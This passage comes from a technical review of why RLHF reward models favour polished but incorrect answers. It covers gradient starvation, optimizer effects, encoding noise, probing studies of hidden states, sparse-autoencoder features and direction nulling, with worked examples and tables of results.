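At the start of training the average is 0.5. If polish predicts 99 percent of labels, the average falls to 0.02, and the model learns correctness at 4 percent of the original speed. If polish predicts 90 percent, the average falls to 0.18. If it predicts 58 percent, the rate estimated earlier for an answer well ahead in style in the Compar:IA votes, the average is 0.49 and there is almost no starvation. All 23 features in the regression by Sharma and colleagues together predicted 71.3 percent of choices. Even if a single style feature predicted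 that many, the average would only fall to 0.41.

Human preferences therefore look too unpredictable for fitting style to severely reduce the gradient that teaches the reward head to use correctness. The effect could be stronger with labels from a single AI judge. It could also arise when a model memorizes its training pairs, because the factor that scales the gradient then shrinks for every pair, whatever the model used to fit it.

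Pezeshki and colleagues note that gradient starvation can prevent overfitting when the dominant feature stays reliable in new data. But a reward model's dominant feature stops being reliable when RLHF or best-of-N sampling produces polished wrong answers that were rare among the training pairs.

### The optimizer and the distance between answers

The "hundredth as fast" calculation holds for plain gradient descent. Most language model training uses Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Rich and the Simple* that Adam's first step depends only on the sign of each entry of the gradient. In the example, the weights on correctness and polish would then move by the same amount, and correctness would add to the score a tenth as fast as polish rather than a hundredth. On six benchmark datasets with misleading features,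 Vasudeva and colleagues' networks did better when trained with Adam than with ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

Adam does not fully solve this problem. In the demonstration by Pezeshki and colleagues, switching to Adam did not make the network use the vertical position. Real hidden states may also spread a feature such as correctness over many entries that carry other features too. Taking equal steps for each entry would then not guarantee equal steps for each feature.

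A similar imbalance exists between whole pairs. The size of a pair's update to w is σ(−w·d) times the length of d, so two pairs that the head misjudges equally badly can change w by very different amounts. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured this in *When Distance Distracts* on RewardBench, a benchmark with sections for chat, safety and reasoning. A refusal and a harmful answer share little text and have hidden states that are far apart, while a correct program and a copy with one logical error are nearly identical in both text and hidden states. Reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and produced the weakest updates on average, although a small difference in the text often decides whether the answer is right.

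Xie and colleagues then changed the loss to divide each pair's contribution by the distance between its two hidden states, relative to a running average. They trained reward models from two small language models on two datasets of 80,000 pairs and compared them with models trained with the standard loss. The percentages below are accuracies on the reasoning section.

| Language model and training data | Standard loss | Rescaled loss |
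|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 |

Each row uses the same labels and starting model, so the labels can't account for the difference. The standard loss failed to extract something that was available. It is less clear what that was, because the backbone was also trained and may have learned to encode the relevant differences better. The gains are modest outside the reasoning section. For the one pair of models that Xie and colleagues tested on RM-Bench, overall accuracy rose from 57.9 to 59.0 percent.

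### Noise in the encoding

The reward head can only use what the hidden state contains, even when the labels reward correctness and training runs to completion. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) cites a proof that two-layer networks whose last layer is retrained learn the relevant features well only when the noise associated with those features is small.

Noise distorts the weights in a similar way in linear regression, where the effect can be calculated by hand. Linear regression replaces the yes-or-no label with a graded one, so its numbers don't carry over exactly to Bradley-Terry training. For each pair, let c be the difference in correctness and s the difference in style, both scaled to variance 1, with correlation ρ. The label is βc·c + βs·s plus unrelated error, where βc and βs are the labelers' weights. The hidden state gives s exactly, but it gives c with added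 independent noise of variance v, which might come from topics where the backbone is unsure of the facts.

Least squares chooses the head's weights wc and ws to satisfy two equations, with the variances and covariances of the inputs on the left and their covariances with the label on the right:

$$(1+v)\,w_c + \rho\, w_s = \beta_c + \rho\,\beta_s$$

$$\rho\, w_c + w_s = \rho\,\beta_c + \beta_s$$

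The solution is

$$w_c = \frac{\beta_c(1-\rho^2)}{1+v-\rho^2}, \qquad w_s = \beta_s + \frac{\rho\,\beta_c\, v}{1+v-\rho^2}$$

Without noise, the head recovers the labelers' weights. As v grows, the weight on correctness shrinks towards zero. If style and correctness are positively correlated, the weight on style also rises, towards βs + ρβc, because style helps predict the correctness that the noise obscures. These weights are the best a linear head can do on the training pairs, but they score polished but false answers too highly.

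Two invented cases show how different causes can produce nearly the same head. In case A, the hidden state encodes correctness perfectly, but labelers care ten times as much about style. In case B, labelers care twice as much about correctness as about style, but the encoding is noisy. Both heads then score a plain correct answer against a polished wrong one, with c = +1 and s = −1 for the correct answer relative to the wrong one.

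| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers' weights (βc, βs) | 0.1, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| Correlation ρ | any below 1 | 0.5 |
| Noise variance v | 0 | 3 |
| Head's weights (wc, ws) | 0.1, 1 | 0.2, 0.9 |
| Score of the correct answer minus the polished wrong one | −0.9 | −0.7 on average |
| Accuracy of a head refitted to correctness | 100% | about 72% |

Both heads give the higher score to the wrong answer. In case A the labelers would have made the same choice, since their own weights give 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. In case B the labelers would have chosen the correct answer (1 − 0.5 = 0.5), so the head reverses their preference. Yet the two heads have similar weights, so someone who looked only at w would conclude that both rely mainly on style.

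The last row of the table distinguishes case A from case B. It is for a new head, fitted on the same hidden states to verified correctness and tested on pairs where c is +1 or −1 and the right answer is the more polished one exactly half the time. Style doesn't predict correctness on these pairs, so the new head can use only the correctness signal. In case A the signal has no noise, and the head makes no mistakes. In case B the head is right when Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of √3 doesn't reverse a signal of size 1, which happens about 72 percent of the time. Refitting experiments on real reward models rely on this difference.

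Case A fits the readout explanation and case B the weak-encoding explanation, but there is no sharp boundary between them. If the noise variance in case B is lowered from 3 to 0.5, a head refitted to correctness is right on about 92 percent of style-balanced pairs, which most people would call a usable signal. The preference-trained head, with weights of 0.6 on correctness and 0.7 on style, still scores the polished wrong answer 0.1 higher on average. Moderate noise can therefore reverse the ranking of answers like Canberra and Sydney while leaving enough information for a better head to usually rank them correctly.

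### When the backbone trains too

With a frozen backbone, an update on one pair affects every other answer in a simple way. Razin and colleagues derive the change in the score of a new answer with hidden state h′, for a learning rate η:

$$\Delta r' = \eta\,\sigma(-w \cdot d)\,(h' \cdot d)$$

The reward gap between two new answers therefore changes in proportion to the dot product of d with the difference between their representations. A label that favours a true statement over a false one in geography improves the ranking of chemistry answers only if true and false answers differ in a similar direction in both subjects. If the two directions are at right angles, the geography label has no effect on how the chemistry answers are ranked. The same holds for bold type, but formatting looks much the same in any subject, so its direction is more likely to be shared.

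Training the backbone adds terms to this formula that depend on the details of the network. Razin and colleagues trained whole models to check whether their conclusions still hold. They compared explicit reward models, which have a linear head, with implicit ones, which score an answer by how much more probable it is under the trained language model than under a reference model. The training answers expressed agreement or disagreement with a statement, and the test used paraphrases of those answers. The explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. The implicit models ranked about 2 percent correctly, because raising the probability of particular words can lower the score of an answer that says the same thing in different words.

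A reward model with a linear head can generalize by meaning when its hidden states represent the meaning clearly, as they evidently do for agreement, so the head does not by itself tie the model to surface wording. But when Razin and colleagues trained on general chat and tested on math and code, the explicit models lost their advantage over the implicit ones, which did as well or better.

The preference loss also trains the backbone through w. In the derivation by Xie and colleagues, w is a factor in the gradient that reaches the backbone, so each update changes the hidden states only according to the effect on their position along the current w. If the labels favor correct answers, the backbone can learn to move those answers further along w, even if w itself hardly changes. When the labels don't reward correctness, whatever the backbone encodes about it in other directions is left over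 from pretraining, and the preference loss has no term that would preserve it.

When the backbone is also trained, the scale of features matters again, and the loss no longer has the simple minimum of logistic regression. Hermann and colleagues built datasets with two features, one that predicted the label 90 percent of the time and another that did so 85 percent of the time but had 64 times the scale. Networks with nonlinear hidden layers relied too much on the larger, less reliable feature, and deeper networks did so more. But these networks started from random weights, while a reward model's backbone is pretrained and may already make a feature such as correctness easy to extract.

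More data can make a model less likely to rely on a shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the complexity of a rule and how well it predicts the data. With few examples, this trade-off favors a simple shortcut. With more examples, the shortcut's errors add up, and at some point the trade-off favors a more complex rule that predicts better. For a reward model, this shift would require enough pairs in which plain correct answers beat polished wrong ones.

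LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyze what happens when such pairs are very rare. In their setup, the correct label depends on whether two inputs agree, which a network can learn only by combining them. A third input matches the label in nearly every example. A two-layer network trained on logistic loss learns this third input first, and exponentially fast. If the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero quickly enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100 percent on ordinary examples and zero on the exceptions, even with enough data to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut. When the share of exceptions stays constant, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule in a separate group of neurons but keeps the shortcut. A reward model could likewise learn to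 score correctness and still add points for bold type.

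## Whether correctness can still be read from a reward model's hidden states

A reward head can use correctness only if the backbone still encodes it when training ends. Pretraining probably left some trace of it there. But developers typically train the backbone and the head together, as *Probing Preference Representations* notes, and this can change or erase features that don't help predict the labels.

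### How preference training could erase correctness

The preference loss acts on the top hidden state only along w, but it can still disturb other directions, depending on which layers it changes. Suppose the last layer just multiplies the state u below it by a matrix M, so that h = Mu, and developers train only M. One step on a preference pair then changes the hidden state of any other answer by

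$$\Delta h' = \eta\,\sigma(-w \cdot d)\,\big[(u_+ - u_-)\cdot u'\big]\,w$$

Here u₊ and u₋ belong to the preferred and rejected answers, and u′ to the other answer. The final w is multiplied by a single number, so the state moves only along w. If the difference between the states of true and false answers is perpendicular to w, this step leaves that difference intact.

A step on the layer below instead changes u along Mᵀw. This changes h along MMᵀw, which is generally not the direction of w. The movement at right angles to w is a side effect that can bring true and false answers closer together or push them further apart. Because this movement doesn't affect the score, the loss doesn't correct it. Such side effects are hard to avoid because real layers are nonlinear and all change at once.

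Late layers are probably the most likely to lose information about correctness. Many later computations may depend on a feature in an early layer, but a feature in the top layer is of no use unless it affects the score. The backbone could even reduce the top layer's state to a single number, the score, without increasing the loss.

Without its bias, the toy head with weights of 0.4 on correctness and 1.2 on polish gives the four kinds of answer scores of 0 (false and plain), 0.4 (true and plain), 1.2 (false and polished) and 1.6 (true and polished). No single threshold separates the true answers from the false ones. If the four kinds are equally common, the best linear probe on the score is right 75 percent of the time, even though the score does respond to correctness. The head that ignores correctness gives equally polished true and false answers identical scores, so the probe can do no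 better than chance.

In one experiment, *Probing Preference Representations* trained reward models for a single pass over 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs in batches of 256, or about 200 to 1,600 updates. This is very little compared with pretraining, so in practice, training seems unlikely to erase all information about correctness.

Preference training could also make correctness easier to find. At the end of an answer, an ordinary language model predicts what text comes next, which may depend very little on whether the answer was true. Labels that favor correct answers even slightly can train the backbone to carry information about correctness to the last token. Researchers would have to probe that token before and after preference training to learn whether it holds more or less of this information.

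### A probing benchmark for reward models

The most direct measurements come from MRMBench, the benchmark in *Probing Preference Representations*. It covers about 30 reward models. For each model, the researchers trained separate linear probes for the answer's correctness, harmlessness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, using the top layer's hidden state at the last token.

The correctness labels come from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers from 0 to 4. The easy version of the test has two classes, incorrect (rated 0 to 2) and correct (rated 3 or 4). The hard version separates the 3s ("partially correct") from the 4s. The researchers used 12,996 answers to train the correctness probes and 1,038 to test them. The table gives the accuracies, in percent, for some models based on the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The last row is an inference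 from the published scores.

| Model | Two classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct (starting model) | 61.8 | 42.4 |
| FsfairX | 69.8 | 44.9 |
| URM-LLaMA-3 | 77.2 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (starting model) | 69.4 | 46.5 |
| QRM | 70.3 | 49.3 |
| GPM | 72.6 | 51.5 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 | 72.7 | 50.0 |
| URM-LLaMA-3.1 | 75.6 | 52.1 |
| Always guessing the largest class | 74.5 | about 47 |

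All 11 reward models that MRMBench lists on these two bases score higher than the corresponding Instruct model in both versions of the test. Without the table's last row, these scores would suggest that preference training preserves information about correctness and makes it easier to read.

### What a constant guess would score

The last row matters because some of the probes seem to have learned only which class is most common. Three reward models built on unrelated networks (Mistral 7B, Gemma 2B and OpenLLaMA 3B) all score exactly 74.5 on correctness. A fourth, UltraRM-13B, has almost the same six scores as the Gemma model but in a different order, probably because one figure was put in the wrong column. Probes that give every answer the same label would automatically produce such matches, which are unlikely to arise by chance from different hidden states.

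*Probing Preference Representations* gives the class balance only for the training data, where 60 percent of answers count as correct, but its probe scores can be used to estimate the balance of the test data. On harmlessness, the Gemma model scores 54.5 with two classes and 45.5 with three. These scores add up to 100, as they would if the probe called everything harmful in one version and everything harmless in the other. On correctness with three classes, the Gemma and OpenLLaMA models both score 27.2, while three other reward models score 47.0 or 47.1. If 27.2 is the share of partially correct answers and 47 is the share of fully correct ones, their sum should match the 74.5 in the two-class version, and it is within 0.3 points.

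About three quarters of the test answers are probably correct, so a probe could score 74.5 by labeling every answer "correct". Only the two URM models score higher. The other scores in the two-class column are hard to interpret. A probe that labeled a random 90 percent of answers "correct" would score about 69.6, close to Llama 3.1 Instruct, and at 96 percent it would score about 72.5, close to GPM. The apparent gain from preference training could therefore just be a greater tendency to label answers "correct". However, a probe that correctly classified 70 percent of the correct answers and 70 percent of the incorrect ones would also score 70, and its labels would carry real information about correctness. Accuracy can't distinguish these cases, but AUC could.

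The three-class version is better evidence because a constant guess scores only about 47 on it. Six reward models score between 49.3 and 52.3, including all five Llama-based models in the table that beat the constant guess. The best of the six beats it by about 5 percentage points, or about 55 of 1,038 answers, while the sampling error on such a score is about 1.5 points. At least some reward models therefore keep information related to the correctness ratings in the same hidden state that the head uses. One of them is URM-LLaMA-3-8B, which gave a false sentence almost the same score as a true one in the Schrödinger's cat example.

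These scores probably underestimate what the hidden states contain. Each correctness probe got about 100 updates, at a learning rate of at most 0.00005, so it may have stopped far from the best weights. The verbosity results suggest that such short training is a problem. With two classes, no reward model scores above 82.2, which appears to be what a constant guess would score. Yet Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models can respond strongly to length, so their hidden states must contain some information about it. With three classes of more even size, the verbosity probe for URM-LLaMA-3.1 scores 70.1, well above the 62 or so that a constant guess would score. A poor score in the two-class test is therefore weak evidence that the hidden states lack the information.

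### What the ratings and the comparison measure

The HelpSteer labels are people's judgments of correctness and may not match the truth. *HelpSteer* (2023) reports that annotators took a training course and a test on 35 sample responses before rating each answer on five attributes. The correctness scale combines accuracy with completeness, since a 3 means an answer is mostly accurate but missing a small amount of information. A probe could therefore predict some of these labels by detecting that an answer is incomplete.

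Raters also can't always check the facts. The instructions for the successor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), let annotators mark themselves as unsure when they cannot verify key information. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers miss many more errors in assertive text. If HelpSteer's raters did the same, a probe trained on their ratings would learn to associate an assertive tone with correctness, and might then classify the confident Sydney answer as correct. Some labels are easy to defend, such as "incorrect" for an answer that lists memory and language among the human senses. But without independent checks, we can't tell from the MRMBench scores how much the probes detected actual correctness rather than the appearance of it.

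*Probing Preference Representations* gives conflicting descriptions of the starting models it uses as baselines. According to the main text, they were trained as reward models, but according to the caption of the full results table, they were not trained on preference data. If the main text is right, the table compares reward models with other reward models and can't show what preference training preserves. Even if the caption is right, the Instruct models had already been through preference tuning as language models, so any loss from that stage would affect both the baselines and the reward models.

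The benchmark's researchers also trained ten reward models on different amounts of preference data and used each one for RLHF. Reward models with higher probe accuracy on correctness produced language models whose answers GPT-4 more often judged to be correct, with a correlation above 0.8. This correlation could appear even if the head made no use of the information that the probe found, because the ten models differed in size and training data, and more of either could have improved both the hidden states and the scores.

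The researchers also tried to identify which properties a particular score relies on. They grouped the hidden states of labeled answers into clusters and measured how far a new answer's state was from the center of each. They took a short distance to the correctness clusters as a sign that the reward depended on correctness. But this distance doesn't involve w, so replacing the head would change every score and leave all the distances the same. The distances can therefore show which labeled answers a new answer resembles, but not which properties the head responds to. They were still useful in RLHF, where discarding answers that were far from every cluster raised the trained model's win rate from 57.4 to 62.5 percent, perhaps because reward models are less reliable on unfamiliar answers.

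### ArmoRM's labeled scores

One of ArmoRM's 19 scores is called correctness, and each score is a linear function of the top hidden state. A probe trained on that state to predict, for example, whether the correctness score is above its median should therefore succeed almost by construction, because some weight vector already produces the score. High accuracy would confirm that the score is a linear readout, which is already clear from the model's design. It would not show whether the Canberra answer gets a higher correctness score than the Sydney one.

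The score's name only reflects which ratings the developers fitted it to. To test whether it measures correctness, researchers would need answers with independently verified labels, preferably in pairs that differ in little besides correctness. MRMBench does train its probe on labels from outside the model, but ArmoRM scores 69.8 there with two classes and 44.9 with three. Both scores are lower than always guessing the same class would achieve, so they don't establish that ArmoRM's top layer encodes correctness.

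### Evidence from different layers

If preference training erases correctness mainly in late layers, a probe should do better in the middle layers than at the top. *Probing Preference Representations* compared layers 4, 12, 24 and 32 of GPM-Llama-3.1-8B, and layers 4, 8, 14 and 18 of a smaller reward model built on Gemma. In both, the top layer gave the best results. This is evidence against a large loss near the output, although the weaknesses of the probes apply here too. Testing only four layers could also miss a peak just below the top, and without the same measurements on the models before preference training, it is unclear what the training changed.

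*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) studied layers in more detail in Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of the finished answer. Such models usually learn from labels on individual steps rather than from preference pairs. Using the model to choose among five candidates for each next step raised the accuracy of some standard math models by more than 70 percent in relative terms. It didn't help reasoning models, which write out long trains of thought, and lowered their accuracy by up to 14 percent.

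To find out why, they recorded the reward model's activity on 12,000 steps from each language model and trained linear probes at every layer to predict the reward, not whether the step was correct. For steps by standard math models, the early layers predicted almost none of the variation in reward, and the probes did best in the second half of the network. For steps by reasoning models, the probes explained more than 60 percent of the variation in reward from the second layer onward, so most of the variation was predictable before the reward model could have done much processing of the mathematics.

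Dontsov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model judges reasoning text by superficial features. They then trained sparse autoencoders and found 50 features in layer 15 that were much more active on text from reasoning models than on text from standard ones. Of these, 40 responded to whitespace, special characters and other details of presentation, and 10 to mathematical content or discourse. But the researchers selected features for how well they separated two kinds of text that are formatted differently, so it isn't surprising that most of them respond to formatting. They didn't test whether changing the features changes the reward. The results make it plausible that this one model relies on style, but they don't show how well any layer encodes correctness. The large gains with standard math models suggest that the reward does reflect something about correctness for those models.

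### Probes on general language models

The largest comparison between probes and reward models is *JudgeBreak*, from a 2026 ICML workshop. It covers 95 evaluation settings, including creative writing, summarization, safety and text in ten languages. Probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-32B, a general language model, picked the better text 78.1 percent of the time on average. The best reward model or GPT-5.4 judge without task-specific examples was right 70.1 percent of the time.

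A linear readout of hidden states beat finished reward models, which fits the readout explanation but doesn't establish it, because the hidden states came from a different model, Qwen3-32B. The reward models may have encoded less than Qwen3-32B, or encoded just as much and used it badly, and the accuracies are compatible with both. The probes also had the advantage of training on labels for each task, while the reward models applied a general standard of quality learned from their own training data. In much of the benchmark, "better" is a matter of taste and can't be checked independently.

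In tests on six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, selecting the best layer for the task improved the probes' accuracy by 8 points on average, which is about as large as their whole advantage over the best reward model or judge. A standard reward head always takes its input from the top layer, but some of the useful information in a general language model may be easier to read from a lower layer. The best layer differed between architectures, so developers couldn't use a fixed rule for where to attach the head.

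On creative writing that experts had rated, the probes reached 96 percent accuracy, while reward models agreed with the experts only 11 to 15 percent of the time. Reversing the reward models' choices would match the experts 85 to 89 percent of the time, so the reward itself reflects something that separates good from bad writing by the experts' standards, but with the wrong sign. A weak encoding would push agreement towards 50 percent. For taste, at least, a reward model can fail badly even when it encodes plenty of relevant information. It's less clear that correctness behaves this way, since the signal could be a feature such as ornate style, which experts dislike and ordinary annotators like.

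The probes had no such advantage on tasks where annotators disagreed about quality. On cross-cultural comparisons from PRISM and creativity ratings from Chatbot Arena, every method stayed at or below 57 percent. A probe can't recover a consistent property from inconsistent labels, which is another reason to prefer answers that can be checked with a program or answer key.

### The missing experiment

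As of October 2026, no published study appears to probe a reward model layer by layer for correctness with independently verified labels. Researchers already probe general language models this way. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer. Where possible, the incorrect answer is one of the model's own mistakes, which helps to keep the two answers similar in style but doesn't guarantee it. *LUMOS* trains a separate probe at every layer and chooses the best layer on held-out development data.

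*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) labels candidate programs by whether they pass or fail, so the labels don't depend on anyone's impression of the code. Its probes use the hidden states of a language model prompted to judge a program. In one method, the researchers take the difference between the states of a passing and a failing candidate for the same problem, then find the main direction these differences share across problems. Taking the difference removes whatever depends only on the problem, much as the Bradley-Terry loss does.

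Applying these methods to a reward model and the language model it started from, with the same answers in both, would show whether preference training erases information about correctness and at which layers. Suppose a probe could distinguish the Canberra and Sydney answers at every layer of the starting model, but only up to layer 25 of a 32-layer reward model. A new head would then be of little use on the top layer but might work on layer 25. If the probe succeeded at the top layer of both models, the information would have survived training, and the wrong ranking would have to come from the weights in w. The probe would also have to pass controls showing that it detects correctness rather than something correlated with it.

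## Which features the reward head responds to

Any information about correctness in the top hidden state can affect the score only through the head's weights, w. Researchers can compare w with the direction in which the hidden state moves when a feature changes. They can also remove that direction from the hidden state and measure how the scores change.

### Comparing w with a feature's direction

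Suppose that hedging an answer moves its hidden state by a vector d. The score then changes by

$$w \cdot d = \|w\|\,\|d\|\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between w and d. The length of d matters as well as the cosine, so a feature with a small cosine can still change the score a lot if it moves the hidden state far. For two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine is typically about 0.016 in size (1 divided by the square root of 4,096).

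Nadaf estimated a direction for each of six concepts by averaging the differences between the hidden states of positive and negative examples. The table gives the cosine between each direction and w in two reward models.

| Concept | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 0.074 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | −0.052 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.080 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.047 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.062 |
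| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.080 |

All six concepts appear to raise Skywork's score, but the table is poor evidence that Skywork rewards confidence. Confidence and hedging are opposites, so if their directions captured nothing else, one cosine would be roughly the negative of the other. Both are positive, which suggests that the two directions share a component unrelated to confidence, perhaps because the positive examples were also longer or better written. If each direction is the same shared part plus or minus a part specific to confidence, the shared part contributes 0.253 to each cosine, and the confidence part adds or subtracts only 0.008. The other four figures may include the same shared part.

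Nadaf also added multiples of each direction to the hidden state and measured the change in score. Skywork's score rose linearly, by about 1.0 per unit of the agreement direction and 0.7 per unit of the hedging direction. This test probably adds no separate causal evidence, because the library by default adds the direction at the final layer, where the formula above already predicts the result. For all six concepts, the slope is between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine, as expected if both measure the same thing.

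The small values for ArmoRM are also hard to interpret, because Nadaf used the plain average of its 19 weight vectors as w, which ignores how the model mixes their scores for each prompt.

Nadaf tested for bias directly by scoring an answer with and without a feature, but the results are inconclusive. Skywork gave lower scores to confident wording, even though the confidence direction aligns positively with w, while ArmoRM gave it higher scores. The tests used only one to three pairs per feature, and Nadaf describes them as diagnostic rather than statistical.

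The choice of examples can also determine the sign of the cosine. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied eight reward models on pairs in which one answer has the length and structure of a good answer but contains a deliberate fault, focusing on the kinds of fault that each model handled worst. The average cosine between w and the direction from good to faulty answers was −0.05 over all training pairs, so the heads had no general preference for the faulty answer even on these difficult kinds of fault. Over the pairs that the model ranked wrongly, the average was +0.24. This figure had to be positive, because a model ranks a pair wrongly exactly when the faulty answer lies further along w.

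### Where the preference forms

Each layer of these networks adds its output to a running total, and the top hidden state is the final total. Nadaf's "reward lens" takes the dot product of w with the running total after each layer, which gives a provisional score. Comparing these scores for the two answers in a preference pair shows how the gap between them develops across layers. Nadaf records the depth at which this gap first reaches half its final value.

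In Skywork, the average depth for pairs testing correctness was 0.91 of the network, or around layer 29 of 32. It was 0.90 for both helpfulness and safety, and 0.93 for verbosity. ArmoRM's averages were lower, at 0.64 for correctness and 0.78 for safety, and its depths varied far more from pair to pair.

The network may encode correctness before the preference for it appears. An early layer could encode that Canberra is the right answer along a direction perpendicular to w, and a later layer could move this information onto w. The figure for verbosity supports this reading. Earlier layers could easily encode length, a simple property of the text, yet length affects the provisional score as late as correctness does.

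Because the top hidden state is a sum, Nadaf could also split the score exactly into contributions from each layer's attention block and multilayer perceptron (MLP). The last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in 199 of 200 correctness pairs in Skywork. To test whether large contributors are causally important, Nadaf replaced each component's activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the rejected one and measured the change in score. The contributions didn't predict these changes. The rank correlation, averaged over three pairs, one for each of three qualities, was −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM.

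Nadaf's explanation is that other paths through the network compensate when a late component changes. That can't fully explain the result for the last MLP, since only a normalization step and the head come after it. Changing its output at the last token should change the score by roughly the MLP's contribution, yet the measured effect was near zero. The replacement method may be partly responsible, because it lines up the two answers token by token from the start. When the rejected answer is shorter, the preferred answer's last token therefore keeps its original activity. In the earliest layers, the same method is nearly equivalent to replacing one answer's words with the other's. Replacing one early MLP's output changed the score by 30 points, compared with an average gap of 6.4 for helpfulness pairs.

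Neither measurement identifies the features behind a score. A large contribution from the last MLP could reflect the bold type around "Sydney", the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital, or both.

### Features found by sparse autoencoders

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to find candidate features that nobody thought to test. In 2024, the blog post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* applied them to six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF. Each autoencoder had about 32,000 features. The post used a fast approximation to pick the 300 features that seemed to affect the reward most, then removed them one at a time and measured how much the reward actually changed.

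Many of the influential features were superficial. In one test, the answer "I don't know" scored −7.19, lower than both "Paris is the capital of France" and a joke. Web addresses and repeated text also lowered the score. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised the score, as did telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake. Removing the relevant features moved the scores in the expected direction but usually closed only part of the gap.

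The training labels explain some of this. A commenter on the post counted the HH-RLHF pairs in which only one answer contained a secure web address, and found that this answer was rejected in 940 pairs and preferred in 199. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. Always rejecting the answer with the web address would therefore match the label in 83 percent of the first set of pairs, and always rejecting the answer with "I don't know" would match it in 58 percent of the second.

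This reward model was already weak when the post appeared, and the examples were short and unlike its training data. The autoencoders also worked poorly in the later layers, so the results are better evidence about features that eventually influence the reward than about the hidden state the head receives. Later work has used the same tool for narrower purposes. *SAFER* (2025) looks for features related to safety, and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds an autoencoder into a reward model so that each score depends on a few features.

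Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used autoencoders to find and remove formatting features in six newer reward models. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown and one without, and looked for features that were consistently more active on the formatted version. Most of these features were in layers 1 to 3. They then set the top ten features to zero and tested the models on RM-Bench, where either answer in a pair can be the better formatted one. The table gives average accuracy across the six models, in percent.

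| | Correct answer better formatted | Same formatting | Wrong answer better formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
| Ten formatting features set to zero | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 |
| Average formatting difference subtracted | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 |

The first row shows that formatting can outweigh correctness. When both answers are equally well formatted, the models usually rank the correct one first, so their reward heads respond to something related to correctness. When the wrong answer has the better formatting, accuracy falls slightly below chance. Suppressing ten features recovers about a quarter of the lost accuracy, but it lowers accuracy somewhat when the correct answer has the better formatting.

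The last row comes from a cruder method. Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain text from every hidden state at each edited layer, whether or not the answer had formatting. This would lower all scores equally and change no rankings if done right before the head, but in earlier layers it disrupts all the computation that follows. In Skywork, it reversed the preference for formatting instead of removing it, and accuracy fell from 88.9 to 20.8 percent when the correct answer was better formatted.

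### Removing a direction before the head

Nulling avoids both problems. It removes each hidden state's own component along the feature's direction, and it does so right before the head, where no later layer can react. Fein and colleagues take the feature's direction p, scaled to length 1, and replace h with

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The new score is

$$w \cdot h' + b = w \cdot h + b - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$$

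The score loses exactly what the head had added or subtracted for position along p.

Nulling distinguishes a toy head that ignores correctness from one that gives polish more weight. Canberra is (1, 0) and Sydney is (0, 1), where the first number is correctness and the second is polish. Both heads originally score Sydney 0.8 higher. Removing polish makes Sydney (0, 0). The head with weights (0, 0.8) now gives both answers 1.2, because it puts no weight on correctness. The head with weights (0.4, 1.2) gives Canberra 1.2 and Sydney 0.8, so the correct answer scores higher without any change to w.

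Fein and colleagues ran this experiment on five reward models: four recent ones and an older one built on DeBERTa, a smaller type of language model. The questions came from four sets covering general knowledge, academic subjects, reasoning and grade-school math. For each question, the researchers compared a correct and an incorrect answer, each placed in the same fixed sentence, then added the hedge from the Canberra example to the correct one.

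On average, the hedge lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points. The next table shows percentages averaged over the four question sets. The first column is each model's accuracy with the hedge plus its reported drop in accuracy.

| Reward model | Both answers direct | Correct answer hedged | Correct answer hedged, after nulling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 72.8 | 45.7 | 72.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 76.2 | 53.1 | 74.2 |
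| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 74.7 | 52.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 58.7 | 28.1 | 59.5 |
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 40.1 | 49.1 |

With the hedging direction nulled, every model was about as accurate with the hedge as without it. The researchers built that direction from pairs with the same question and answer, so they used no correctness labels, and they left w unchanged. The hidden state must therefore have already contained the information that restored the rankings, and w must have given it some weight. In the four newer models, the reward head did use correctness, but directness outweighed it.

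By comparison, DeBERTa did not reliably score correct answers above incorrect ones even when both were direct, and nulling only brought its accuracy back to chance. Either its head doesn't use correctness on these questions or its hidden state doesn't encode it.

Fein and colleagues also compared direct and hedged versions of the same correct answer. Before nulling, the newer models nearly always preferred the direct version, even on questions where they had ranked a wrong answer first. After nulling, every model preferred the direct version on 56 to 77 percent of the questions it had ranked correctly, depending on the model and question set. On questions it had ranked wrongly, the hedged version won more often than the direct one in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

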